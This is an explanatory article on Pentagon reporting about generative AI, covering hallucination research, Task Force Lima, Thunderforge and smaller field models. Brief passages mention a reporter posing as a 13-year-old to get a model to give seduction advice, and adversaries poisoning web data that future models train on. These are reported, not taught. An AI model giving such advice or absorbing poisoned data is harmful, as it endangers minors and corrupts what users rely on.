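# Patrick Tucker's reporting on generative AI and large language models at the Pentagon

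## Patrick Tucker and the Pentagon's first doubts about ChatGPT, 2023

Patrick Tucker is the science and technology editor of Defense One, a trade publication on US defense for military and security professionals. It was launched in 2013 and belongs to the publisher GovExec. Its journalists also interview officials at live events, and one of the two stories below came from one of them. Before joining Defense One, Tucker was deputy editor of The Futurist for nine years. In 2014 he published *The Naked Future*, a book about how much people can predict from the data that phones and other devices collect. Kirkus Reviews (2014) described it as an "upbeat view of big data". Since 2023 Tucker has covered the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) as it first distrusted chatbots, then studied them, bought them and fought with one supplier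 over the terms of use.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other output from patterns learned in its training data. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, runs on an LLM. When a user types a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can do this without looking up any facts, although some later chatbots can also search the web.

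The result can be a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

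By the spring of 2023, two retired generals who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center were already wary of ChatGPT. Freedberg (2023) interviewed them for *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT*. Jack Shanahan, who used ChatGPT regularly, called hallucination "a showstopper for intelligence". Michael Groen thought practical use was still years away. Both wanted the department to start experimenting anyway.

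### Martell in Baltimore, May 2023

Craig Martell then led the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which was responsible for data and AI across the Pentagon. He had headed machine learning at Lyft and Dropbox, and had taught at the Naval Postgraduate School for more than a decade. On May 3, 2023, he spoke to a room full of software vendors, many of them selling AI, at TechNet Cyber, a trade conference in Baltimore. Tucker reported the talk in *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT*, which ran in Defense One that month. The headline quotes Martell, but in the story Tucker applied the quote more narrowly, to how people might use ChatGPT and similar consumer tools.

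Martell gave two reasons. The first was that the Pentagon's own staff and the public would trust the tool too much, when its makers had not built in safeguards and users had no way to validate its answers. The second was that adversaries could use the same fluent prose for influence campaigns against Americans. He thought the style was a large part of both problems, because readers treat expert-sounding text as authoritative. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer 'scared to death' of potential for AI* (2023), an independent report of the same talk, says he called ChatGPT a "perfect tool for disinformation" and added that the United States was behind in building tools to catch it.

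Martell also said that such tools lack a human understanding of context. The example in Tucker's story is Aza Raskin, whom Tucker calls a reporter. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old and got a language model to give advice on seducing a 45-year-old man.

Tucker and Breaking Defense interpreted Martell's request to vendors differently. Tucker quoted him telling them not to "just sell us the generation" but to work on detection, and took this to mean software that separates machine-written text from human writing. Breaking Defense understood him to be asking for tools that make sure generated information is accurate. Martell probably wanted both, but they serve different purposes. A detector of machine-written text might help against a foreign influence campaign, but it wouldn't help an analyst who already knows that a summary came from a chatbot and needs to find out whether it is true.

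For contrast, Tucker turned to Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's computer infrastructure. The day before, Skinner had given a speech that ChatGPT partly wrote. The speech used more AI than Tucker's description suggests. According to DefenseScoop's *DISA boss asks for industry help to leverage generative AI* (2023), software generated both the text and the audio of the first minute, and Skinner revealed this only afterwards. Asked about Martell's fears, Skinner told reporters that he was not scared and that the department could rise to the challenge.

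Skinner and Martell differed more in mood than in substance. Skinner also warned that generative AI could help some adversaries improve faster, and he told reporters that it had to be "a national-level issue". Tucker noted that Martell was not against AI, even in very high-stakes settings. He complained that easy tools lead buyers to think they can skip training and monitoring them.

The story later describes a more concrete disagreement, over data labeling, which means tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. Steve Wallace, DISA's chief technology officer, listed it as a possible use for the new tools, along with back-office work and drafting contracts. Martell said of AI tools for labeling that "they just don't work". He said labeling works when experts tell the machine, item by item, which is A and which is B. He added that every model is stale by the time the customer gets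 it, because its makers could train it only on old data, so the department needs ways to check that a system is still worth its price. His own first priority was the infrastructure and policies that let data move between commands and across levels of classification.

Tucker also gave his own explanation for why tools like ChatGPT do not always produce sound content, writing that they "pull from human-created sources". He does not quote Martell saying this. The idea reappeared at greater length the following month.

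### Holliday, and the forecast of a knowledge graph

The June 2023 story, *The Pentagon's Ambitious AI Plans Look Less and Less Like ChatGPT*, drew on the Defense One Tech Summit, the publication's own event. Its main source was Maynard Holliday, the Pentagon's deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies. Holliday said the department would not use ChatGPT "in its present instantiation", but that large language models were very useful. He wanted models trained on Defense Department data and run on computers the department controls, in its cloud or on its premises, so that the data would stay encrypted and staff could analyze the results.

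Holliday rejected the product but still wanted the technology. His reasons went beyond accuracy. In an interview that spring for Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to 'own the technical baseline' for AI tech*, he said the department needed control over how such tools evolve and did not want to depend on a single vendor. It would have to build its own body of data, with its own jargon. He did not expect AI ever to be even 99 percent accurate, so commanders would have to get comfortable with a stated level of risk.

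Holliday told the summit that the department would soon hold a meeting on use cases, the specific tasks for which someone proposes a tool. This was almost certainly the June 20–22 conference described in DefenseScoop's *Inside the DOD's trusted AI and autonomy tech review* (2023). More than 200 people from government, universities and industry attended, and language models were one of the twelve tracks. Two months later the Pentagon assigned the study of use cases to a new group, Task Force Lima.

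Other speakers at the summit explained why a Pentagon model would take time. Mike Horowitz, who led an office on emerging capabilities, said that data must be relevant, clean and tagged before AI can use it, and that the department had built its data pipes to be independent of one another. Holliday recalled briefing commanders on autonomy in 2015 and hearing that they would not use it unless they could trust it. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, described earning that trust in one way, through short, repeated exercises in which troops find faults in the software and developers fix them before the next round.

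Near the end of the article, Tucker predicted that CENTCOM's breakthrough in AI would probably resemble a knowledge graph more than a text generator, which he called flashy and buggy. The prediction was his own, but he based it on remarks by a different Moore, Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI who had worked on knowledge graphs at Google and whom CENTCOM had hired as an adviser in April 2023.

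A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them. Each thing (a ship, a company, a bank) is a point, and each relation ("is owned by", "borrowed from") is a labeled line between two points. A program answers a question by following the lines. If a ship takes a strange course, a tracking system can flag it, and a graph can connect the ship to its owner, the owner to a lender, and the lender to three other ships that behaved the same way last month. Andrew Moore gave a similar example of the inferences he wanted, which would connect a vessel's path to its ownership and financing. Tucker's everyday example was the contacts that a social media site suggests, which come partly from a knowledge graph.

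The idea grew out of CENTCOM's experience with Project Maven, a program it had helped launch that used AI to sift drone video so that analysts didn't have to watch hours of it. Such software puts dots on a map, and Moore next wanted to know how the dots were related.

The graph is attractive for intelligence work because every link is a record. If it lists a certain company as the ship's owner, an analyst can check where that entry came from and delete it if the source was bad. A language model stores the same fact only as a faint influence on millions of numerical weights. A graph can still contain false entries, and somebody has to fill it, which raises the same problem as Horowitz's untagged data and Martell's labelers.

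The forecast concerned one command, and it is hard to score because Tucker named no year and no measure of a breakthrough. The headline is easier to judge. It described the Pentagon's plans as moving away from ChatGPT, but by 2026 the department was offering ChatGPT to its whole workforce, as Breaking Defense reported in *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*.

### Why models err, and whether they "lie"

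The June story opens with Tucker's own explanation of why language models make errors. He argued that they write so convincingly because their makers train them on text from millions of websites, and that they are "given to deceit" for the same reason. Because much of what is on the web is untrue, he wrote, the models "frequently lie". He added that even a model trained on carefully selected websites might still hallucinate, but did not explain why.

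Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, supplied an explanation two years later. Their argument starts from training text that contains no errors at all. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from that text and half of random false ones, where the task is to mark each as valid or not. Any language model can take this test, if one counts a statement as marked "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The authors prove that

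error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly produce, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies at that threshold. The standard training objective pushes δ toward zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. That leaves the first term, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones.

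Models can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't reliably tell a correct one from a wrong one unless it has seen it in training, preferably often. The paper shows that the hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a freshly trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

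This covers only the first stage of training. Developers then tune their models, partly to reduce such errors, and a model could in principle respond "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame test scoring for how often models guess instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for an "I don't know" response, so a guess always had the better expected score, as it does for a student on a multiple-choice exam. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. For example, a model told to answer only when more than 90 percent sure would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right one.

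The 2025 paper was theoretical. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), adds an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 49 to 42 percent, which looks worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When wrong answers lost a point, however, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The result supports the claim about incentives but does not show how much of the hallucination in real products comes from them. The claim is also convenient for a company that sells a chatbot, since it moves part of the blame to the people who write the tests.

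Tucker's account is half right. False training data does cause errors, and Kalai and colleagues list it among several factors, but Tucker treated it as the main cause and the deeper problem as an afterthought. The distinction matters for Holliday's plan because a model trained on military records would repeat fewer falsehoods from the web, but those records presumably contain many details that appear only once, such as a unit's position on a given day or a remark in a single report. According to the theory, models are most likely to get such facts wrong. Letting the model search documents while it answers should help, but Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to such systems.

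The same work partly supports Andrew Moore's graph. Kalai and colleagues say that a neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate, as they point out in the 2025 paper, but it would be of little use for drafting a memo.

"Lie" is a loose word for any of this. To lie is to assert something you believe is false in order to deceive. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is passing on someone else's mistake, and a model that fills in an unknown birthday is guessing. The political blog Hot Air objected to the word within days in *The Pentagon's AI is not going to look like ChatGPT* (2023), arguing that ChatGPT cannot attempt to deceive and has no way of knowing that its information is wrong. The second claim is too strong, since researchers whom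 Kalai and colleagues cite found signals inside models that partly predict whether an answer is correct. Tucker's other term, "artificial hallucination", is not much more accurate. The definition he quoted speaks of "seemingly realistic sensory experiences", and a chatbot that invents a date has no such experience. The choice of word matters because a buyer worried about lying would look for a motive, while one worried about guessing would check the answers, especially on obscure points. None of the officials Tucker quoted in the June story spoke of lying.

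## Task Force Lima and the question of acceptable uses

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, founded Task Force Lima on August 10, 2023. Her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023), placed the group under Martell's office and told it to recommend and monitor uses of generative AI across the department. Lima is the military's spoken word for the letter L, as in LLM. Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force*, published with the announcement, is mostly an interview with Martell and calls him the group's leader. His office chaired it, but the CDAO (2023) named Navy captain Xavier Lugo as mission commander. Many later public accounts of the group's work come from Lugo.

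After his warnings in May, Martell was more practical in August. He wanted a set of use cases in which generative AI helped people do their jobs and they could contain its dangers. He never stated a rule for picking them, but his examples imply that a use is acceptable if a person can easily check the output and is responsible when it is wrong.

His easiest example was the first draft of a document. He would accept one from a machine, since he would edit and check it before sending it to his superiors, "because my career is on the line." This works best when the author knows the subject. An officer drafting a memo about her own unit will notice a wrong number, but on an unfamiliar subject she has to look up every fact, which takes up much of the time the draft saved.

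Martell was more guarded about condensing a lot of text into a legal document. He said the department would probably accept this if there were procedures for checking the result easily. How easy it is to check depends on the kind of error. A reader can compare each sentence of a summary with its source passage if the tool points to it, but to find what the summary left out, she has to read the whole original, which is the work she was trying to avoid. Lugo gave an example of such an omission in Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'*. He said a tool that would summarize a person's inbox "sounds great" until it skips the one message ordering them to a meeting with their boss.

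Martell ruled out "anything kinetic", meaning the use of lethal weapons, because the risk from hallucination was too high. The article gives no further reason, but his other examples suggest one. Although a commander is always accountable for a strike, there may not be time to check a machine's answer first, and nobody can edit the result afterwards. The word "kinetic" also leaves a gray area. That November, Hicks listed faster analysis of battle damage, with human oversight, among the promising uses. This analysis doesn't involve using a weapon, but it can determine whether someone fires again.

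Later in 2023, in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Martell gave nearly the same list of low-risk uses and added writing computer code and retrieving facts that people can validate. He stressed that he was not setting official policy. He included code because humans compile it. Compiling is a weaker check than editing, because a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language but accepts a program that runs and computes the wrong answer.

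### Build, buy or fine-tune

In the interview, Martell also described three ways the Pentagon could get its models. It could build its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks), buy one, or fine-tune an open-source model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of data.

Building one would take a great deal of computing power and text, he said. Defense One pointed out that terabytes of jet engine diagnostics and years of drone video are not enough to build a language model. Buying a model avoids both problems but leaves the department dependent on a vendor, which Holliday had not wanted. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing power, but it requires clean data and people who know how to do it, and the model keeps what it learned in its original training. Martell expected the options to need different contracts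 and said it was too early to know what the effort would mean for industry.

Lugo dismissed the first option within eight months. At a think-tank event in March 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024), he said there was "no point" in the department competing with the handful of companies that build foundation models. Each model cost about half a billion dollars and soon needed refreshing. He did not rule out fine-tuned and purpose-built models, which some parts of the department already had. In the press briefing quoted in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima's exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, Hicks had said some of these might make fewer factual errors than public tools, partly because their makers could design them to cite sources.

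### Does more training data mean more hallucination?

Martell had a technical reason to hesitate over commercial models. He doubted that the department's own data was broad enough to make a useful model without pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. But he hypothesized that more pre-training data made hallucinations more likely, so the department would face a trade-off. He did not think scientists knew the answer yet. The article was less cautious, presenting some unreliability as inherent in models that draw on large bodies of text.

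The most direct evidence came a year later from Google DeepMind. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models on a knowledge graph, the kind of database Andrew Moore had favored for CENTCOM, so the researchers knew every fact each model had seen. Each fact had three parts, such as an album, the relation "has track" and a song title. The researchers gave a model the first two parts and counted its completion as a hallucination if it matched nothing in the training set. With model size and length of training fixed, adding facts raised the hallucination rate, as Martell had suspected.

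Larger models, and models that went through the same data more times, did better. But even with only 1 percent of the graph to learn, the largest and longest-trained model got wrong about 5 percent of the facts it had seen. The experiment was unusually hard because each triplet appeared only once per pass through the data and few triplets helped a model guess the others, whereas ordinary text repeats the date of a famous battle thousands of times.

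Repetition seems to matter a great deal. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. An automated system checked about 8,900 references against library databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the authors fitted this curve:

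quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights), S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Quality rose with both P and S, which together explained 60 percent of the variation. Models invented fewer references on subjects that people write about a lot. This doesn't clearly refute Martell, because S is only a proxy for the unknown training data, and the study compared topics rather than training the same model on more or less text.

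The results are consistent if the total amount of data matters less than how many separate facts it contains, how often each fact recurs and how large the model is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* made a similar point about facts that appear once, and *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. The kind of text may matter too. In *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), a model trained on scientific text hallucinated less on scientific questions, while one trained on a diverse mixture did worse. Differences in how the developers cleaned their data may explain part of this gap.

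So Martell's hypothesis fails as a general rule about volume, but it holds for a model of fixed size that must memorize many one-off facts, such as those in the military data Holliday wanted to train on. Hron and colleagues suggest that letting a model look facts up may be more efficient than making it memorize them. A tool that shows its source is also easier to check, which is an advantage under Martell's test.

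Automatic checking is less promising. Martell had called automatic hallucination mitigation an open research problem, and the same experiment included detectors trained to flag false completions. Larger language models produced fewer hallucinations, but the remaining ones were harder to detect.

### From a list of proposals to a new office

Lugo had a core team of about 15 people and an 18-month deadline, which he said Hicks set so that they would not study the problem forever. They began by collecting proposals through an online portal from junior enlisted personnel as well as major commands. Martell counted more than 160 use cases and Hicks more than 180. By December 2023 the total was nearly 200, according to the Department of Defense's *Trust, Responsibility at Core of DoD Approach to AI* (2023), and in March 2024 Lugo put it at close to 230.

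Hicks told reporters that the department had "found" more than 180 instances where the tools could add value. Lugo described the list as a record of demand and estimated that about 60 percent of the entries simply asked for a chatbot. The growing count therefore reflects demand for the technology and does not show that the proposed uses had passed a test.

The task force concentrated on low-risk work. Besides email summaries, Lugo described a tool that would use the military's many policies and manuals to answer personnel questions. He also liked to mention chaplains drafting sermons, a task he was content to leave to public chatbots.

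His plan for judging riskier uses resembled the grading of self-driving cars, which may be good enough for one kind of road but not another. The task force would set an acceptability criterion for each task, such as summarization, and then look for a model mature enough to meet it. This could have turned Martell's informal examples into measurable thresholds.

In March 2024 Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran a series of military experiments for the CDAO, had one group of logistics staff do a planning task using a generative AI tool with checkable sources and another group do the same task without it. He told the CSIS audience that such tools were proving valuable for finding information and writing first drafts, but he gave no scores or error rates.

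Defense One reported that Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, was receiving the task force's recommendations by July 2024. She closed the group that December, about two months before its term was due to end. She explained in Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* that its recommendations were concrete enough to start carrying out.

The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, the three-page public part of the task force's report, found "widespread opportunities" in operational and administrative work, but said that units needed to experiment to realize them. It listed hallucination, poor explainability, security flaws and limited testing methods as limits on where the department could deploy the tools. Pilot projects were already short of computing power and skilled people, and the rules for buying software and approving it for military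 networks were too slow. The office recommended more pilots, more computing power and simpler approvals. It also proposed spreading the task force's remaining work across the department in eight efforts, though it would lead all eight itself.

The CDAO replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it set up with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*, the cell started with $100 million. Of that, $35 million was for four pilots of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, about $40 million was for small businesses, and the rest was for computing, test environments and user trials. Plumb said the cell would deploy a tool only once it reached a level of reliability that would depend on the use, which is close to Lugo's acceptability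 criteria.

### What became of Martell's test

In the summary, the CDAO advised the department to rely on commercial models and to do its own research only where those fall short of military needs. The CDAO also answered Martell's doubt about whether the department had enough uses for generative AI, but it published no figures for time saved or errors made.

Other questions from August 2023 remained unanswered. Defense One had asked whether anyone could measure how unreliable a model was, and the CDAO was still listing weak testing methods as a problem. The summary does not mention the hypothesis about training data or discuss how countries like China might use generative AI against the United States, a subject Defense One had reported as part of the task force's job. Martell wanted interfaces that did not require long, careful prompts, whereas the CDAO recommended educating users. The full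 report may answer some of these questions, but Plumb released only the summary, according to AFCEA, a defense trade association.

Accountability is the part of Martell's test that survived best. DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance 'delves into the risks' of generative AI* describes rules from autumn 2023 that hold personnel responsible for decisions they make with the tools' help and advise them to verify all output. The rules also forbid entering classified or controlled information into public tools. Lugo likewise said that "a human is always accountable", so nobody could blame Google or OpenAI for a bad report.

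Martell would have screened out tasks in advance if their results were not easy to check. The interim guidance instead told each part of the department to document the risks of a use and decide which ones to accept, and left the checking to whoever used the tool. A staff officer who must verify a 40-page summary by morning is fully accountable but may have no realistic way to do it. The nearest official successor to Martell's screen is a guide in the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), which helps project leaders decide whether generative AI suits their task.

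His exclusion of "anything kinetic" does not appear in the summary or in DefenseScoop's account of the guidance. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists command and control, weapons development and autonomous systems among the areas that the task force identified for pilots. These areas are broad and could include uses that are not kinetic, such as drafting a missile test report. Still, in its summary the CDAO asks users to understand a tool's limits before using it in "safety or security critical applications", which implies that some of them will use it for such applications.

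One of Lugo's low-risk examples did reach the whole workforce. In June 2026 the CDAO began moving its search tool for policy documents to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. This use would probably pass Martell's test, as long as the user opens and reads the policy.

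## Companies' offers of planning tools and smaller models

In October 2024, while Task Force Lima was finishing its work, Tucker wrote two stories that questioned what AI companies were selling. In Defense One's *Is ‘Big AI’ beating 'small AI'* (2024), he covered a new paper by Gaël Varoquaux, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker, who argued against the belief that AI improves mainly by getting bigger. They traced the belief to a 2012 paper on image recognition and gathered evidence that energy use rises much faster than performance as models grow. They also thought the belief reinforced itself, because when the field rewards size, researchers neglect small models and a few rich companies decide what gets built.

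The paper did not discuss the military, and Tucker told readers that this extension was his own. He described the Pentagon as pursuing both very large models in data centers and small ones that work on a drone or other equipment without an internet connection. He suggested that troops at a forward base might want a model that picks out one type of vehicle in drone images or recognizes an enemy's electronic weapons by their signals. If researchers concentrate on large models, there will be fewer experts to teach those troops how to build small ones.

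Both of Tucker's interviewees favored small models. Pete Warden, whose company puts AI into devices, said that models for jobs like drone tracking were already good enough, and that the hard part was fitting them onto hardware and into larger systems. Drew Breunig, a data scientist, divided AI into "gods" that replace people across many jobs, "interns" that help an expert who catches their mistakes, and "cogs" that do one job unsupervised with almost no room for error. Martell's first drafts fit the intern category. Most of Tucker's forward-base examples are cogs, and many don't need a language model. One of the military's own projects in the story reads the instruments in helicopter cockpits, which is an image recognition task.

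Tucker gave no figures for military research funding and named no small project that had lost support, so the squeeze was more a reasonable worry than a finding. Jack Corrigan raised a similar worry about policy that December in *America goes all-in on Big AI* (2024), published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. He warned that the first national security memorandum on AI favored frontier models from the big companies and could leave the country reliant on expensive systems.

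Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (March 2026) described several firms, run or financed by veterans, that offered small models meant to work without the cloud. One of their investors, Sherman Williams, said such firms were not trying to "out-train OpenAI" but were making open-source models usable in classified settings. They therefore still depend on a larger developer to pay for pre-training.

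### The data inside commercial models

Tucker's other October story, Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024), covered Khlaaf, West and Whittaker's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper for the AI Now Institute about foundation models that companies build for civilians and then offer to armed forces. Such models train on huge amounts of public text, which often includes personal data, and they find correlations in it. A false match that would do little harm in a list of sales prospects can get a civilian killed in a list of targets. *Mind the Gap* also objected that an adversary can publish poisoned material on the web for future models to train on. Tucker added that the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had called commercial foundation models "not recommended for operational use cases."

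Tucker cited an error rate of nearly 10 percent, reported by the Israel-based publication +972, for Lavender, a program Israel used to draw up target lists in Gaza. But he grouped Lavender with foundation models without explaining how it works, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a language model would do the same job.

Both objections also apply to smaller models, because a startup that fine-tunes an open-source model inherits whatever was in that model's original training data. Khlaaf told Defense One that companies were not offering models trained purely on military data, roughly the kind Holliday had wanted in 2023. Martell doubted that the department had enough varied text to train one, which may explain why companies were not offering them.

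### Thunderforge

Five months later, on March 5, 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced that Scale AI, a San Francisco company, would lead a prototype planning tool called Thunderforge for an undisclosed price. The tool would use large commercial models and serve Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which faces China, and European Command (EUCOM), which faces Russia. According to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*, Anduril would contribute Lattice, its software for combining data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft would supply language models. Stars and Stripes (2025) also listed Google as a supplier.

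The staff work it was meant to speed up is mostly tedious. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* listed some of the information planners need, including unit readiness reports, ammunition stocks and the loads bridges can carry. Much of this sits in old, incompatible computer systems, and officers spend hundreds of hours pulling it together. The solicitation, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), called for software that would summarize such material, draft plans and orders, and play out courses of action to compare their risks. It also called for audit trails so that an officer could see where a recommendation came from.

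Dan Tadross, a Scale AI executive and former Marine, told Stars and Stripes that Thunderforge was for commanders' planning, not for front-line decisions about using weapons. It is still in the same gray area as battle damage analysis, because a campaign plan determines which ships are within range when someone fires.

The design relied on agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from an IEEE Spectrum article, describes several of them working as digital staff officers. Each would look for weaknesses in a plan, and the system would eventually search internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations. Tadross said this would move the human operator from being "in the loop", managing a single process, to being "on the loop", judging the options that the agents produce. The operator would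 save time by no longer following every step, but would also find it harder to identify the step that went wrong. Bryce Goodman, who led the program for the Defense Innovation Unit, admitted that a model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Any planner would notice that error, but would be much more likely to miss a port that can unload only half of what the plan assumes.

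*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (Defense One, 2025) reports that INDOPACOM planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. This was probably the June 2025 tabletop exercise where, according to IEEE Spectrum, the command tested some of Thunderforge's functions. The project was still at an early stage.

The next public result came from the seller, Scale AI. In autumn 2026, its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertised an eBook with "real-world results" from Thunderforge and a 36 percent cut in planning time. The number appears to come from a test described in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Breaking Defense item discussing a Scale AI eBook. In that test, an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster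 than control groups and that their work was at least as good.

A test with control groups is better evidence than a demonstration, but mission analysis is only one of seven steps in the US joint planning process. If mission analysis took a third of planning time, cutting it by 36 percent would shorten the whole process by 12 percent. The summary omits how many teams took part and who judged their work. Scale AI conceded in a paper on AI-enabled wargaming that experiments in the field had produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing.

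It is unclear whether Thunderforge will become a permanent system. In June 2026 the CDAO announced Agent Network, which it was building with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. Its agents scan intelligence and give commanders options "within seconds", including possible targets, though the CDAO said they would not select or strike targets by themselves. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) named Palantir and the firm Lumbra as key contractors and did not mention Scale AI or Thunderforge.

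### Models for when the link is cut

In May 2025 Defense One interviewed people from OpenAI, Scale AI and EUCOM for a special broadcast. The resulting story, which also ran in Nextgov as *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, returned to Tucker's question from October, this time drawing mostly on people from companies that sell models.

Tadross made the military case for smaller models. A chatbot in the cloud needs a link to a data center for every question. An enemy can jam that link by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, and a unit that transmits risks giving away its position. Tadross said that troops in such a war could not radio back to an operations center or take a data center to the first island chain, the line of islands off the coast of China. Tadross suggested that "maybe there is a smaller-parameter model that could run on a laptop".

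A model needs memory roughly equal to its number of parameters times the size of each one. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, while one with a trillion needs about 500 gigabytes and is too large. The smaller model will usually contain less knowledge and be worse at reasoning, but Williams, the investor, argued that a model "85% as capable" is better than GPT-5 in a data center that troops can't reach.

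A local model also receives no new information once its link goes down. It could still search a repair manual or help draft an order from what the unit already knows, but it would lack new satellite pictures. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, ran into the same problem while working with Special Operations Command Pacific on small computing clusters for troops. Joshua Hobgood of AWS said the design assumed a connection until fighting began, so that the system could keep learning until then. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) reported the plan but no test of the clusters with the connection cut.

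"Smaller" had a different meaning for OpenAI. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, described tools for the US national laboratories that used more specialized data and did not have to reach outside a secure perimeter. Staying inside the perimeter protects secrets, but the model can still be large, because a nuclear laboratory can run it on its own supercomputers. Baker also reportedly said that OpenAI had products meeting FedRAMP requirements for secret and top-secret information. That can't be right as written, since FedRAMP is the government's security review for cloud services that handle unclassified data. Less than a year later, OpenAI presented its cloud-only deal with the Pentagon as a safeguard, because a model that stays in the cloud can't go into a weapon.

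Data was the other obstacle. Tadross recalled from his time at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory that records sat in separate databases without the context needed to explain them. If an aircraft had changed its route, the reason might exist only in a chat system whose contents nobody collected, so a model trained on the flight records could not learn it. Scale AI sells the labeling that is supposed to fix this, which gave Tadross a commercial interest in the diagnosis, but Horowitz and Martell, who had no such interest, had said much the same in 2023.

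EUCOM's David Wiltse said that after eight to ten months of work, the command's shared picture of operations drew on about 200 live data sources, up from about three authoritative ones. Most of the data EUCOM needs belongs to others, such as intelligence agencies or the services, which made its flow hard to automate. The daily count of people, equipment and munitions in Europe had previously been a PowerPoint slide made almost entirely by hand.

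Reaching 200 feeds shows that engineers can connect that many sources to Maven, the program EUCOM had joined. It is not evidence about language models, even though the figure appears in a story about them. Maven began with software for sifting drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform that joins data feeds on one screen and uses computer vision to mark possible targets. Central Command's version already drew on 179 sources in 2024. Wiltse did not report whether the picture had become more accurate, and a language model that answers questions from 200 feeds could pick up a mistake from any of them.

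### Donovan at the Army War College

The most useful check on the planning claims came from the Army War College, which used Donovan, another Scale AI system, in a weeklong war game at the secret level in late May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) reported in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan could not calculate or reason about geography and had a poor memory.

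Donovan would generate travel times from its data instead of calculating them. A calculation would show, for example, that if a convoy 20 kilometers long drives 240 kilometers at 40 kilometers an hour, the first vehicle arrives after six hours and the last half an hour later. Donovan's weakness in geography made it even less reliable for movement tables, which list when each unit leaves and arrives. It also could not retain earlier rounds of work unless users managed this for it, so it learned little from them.

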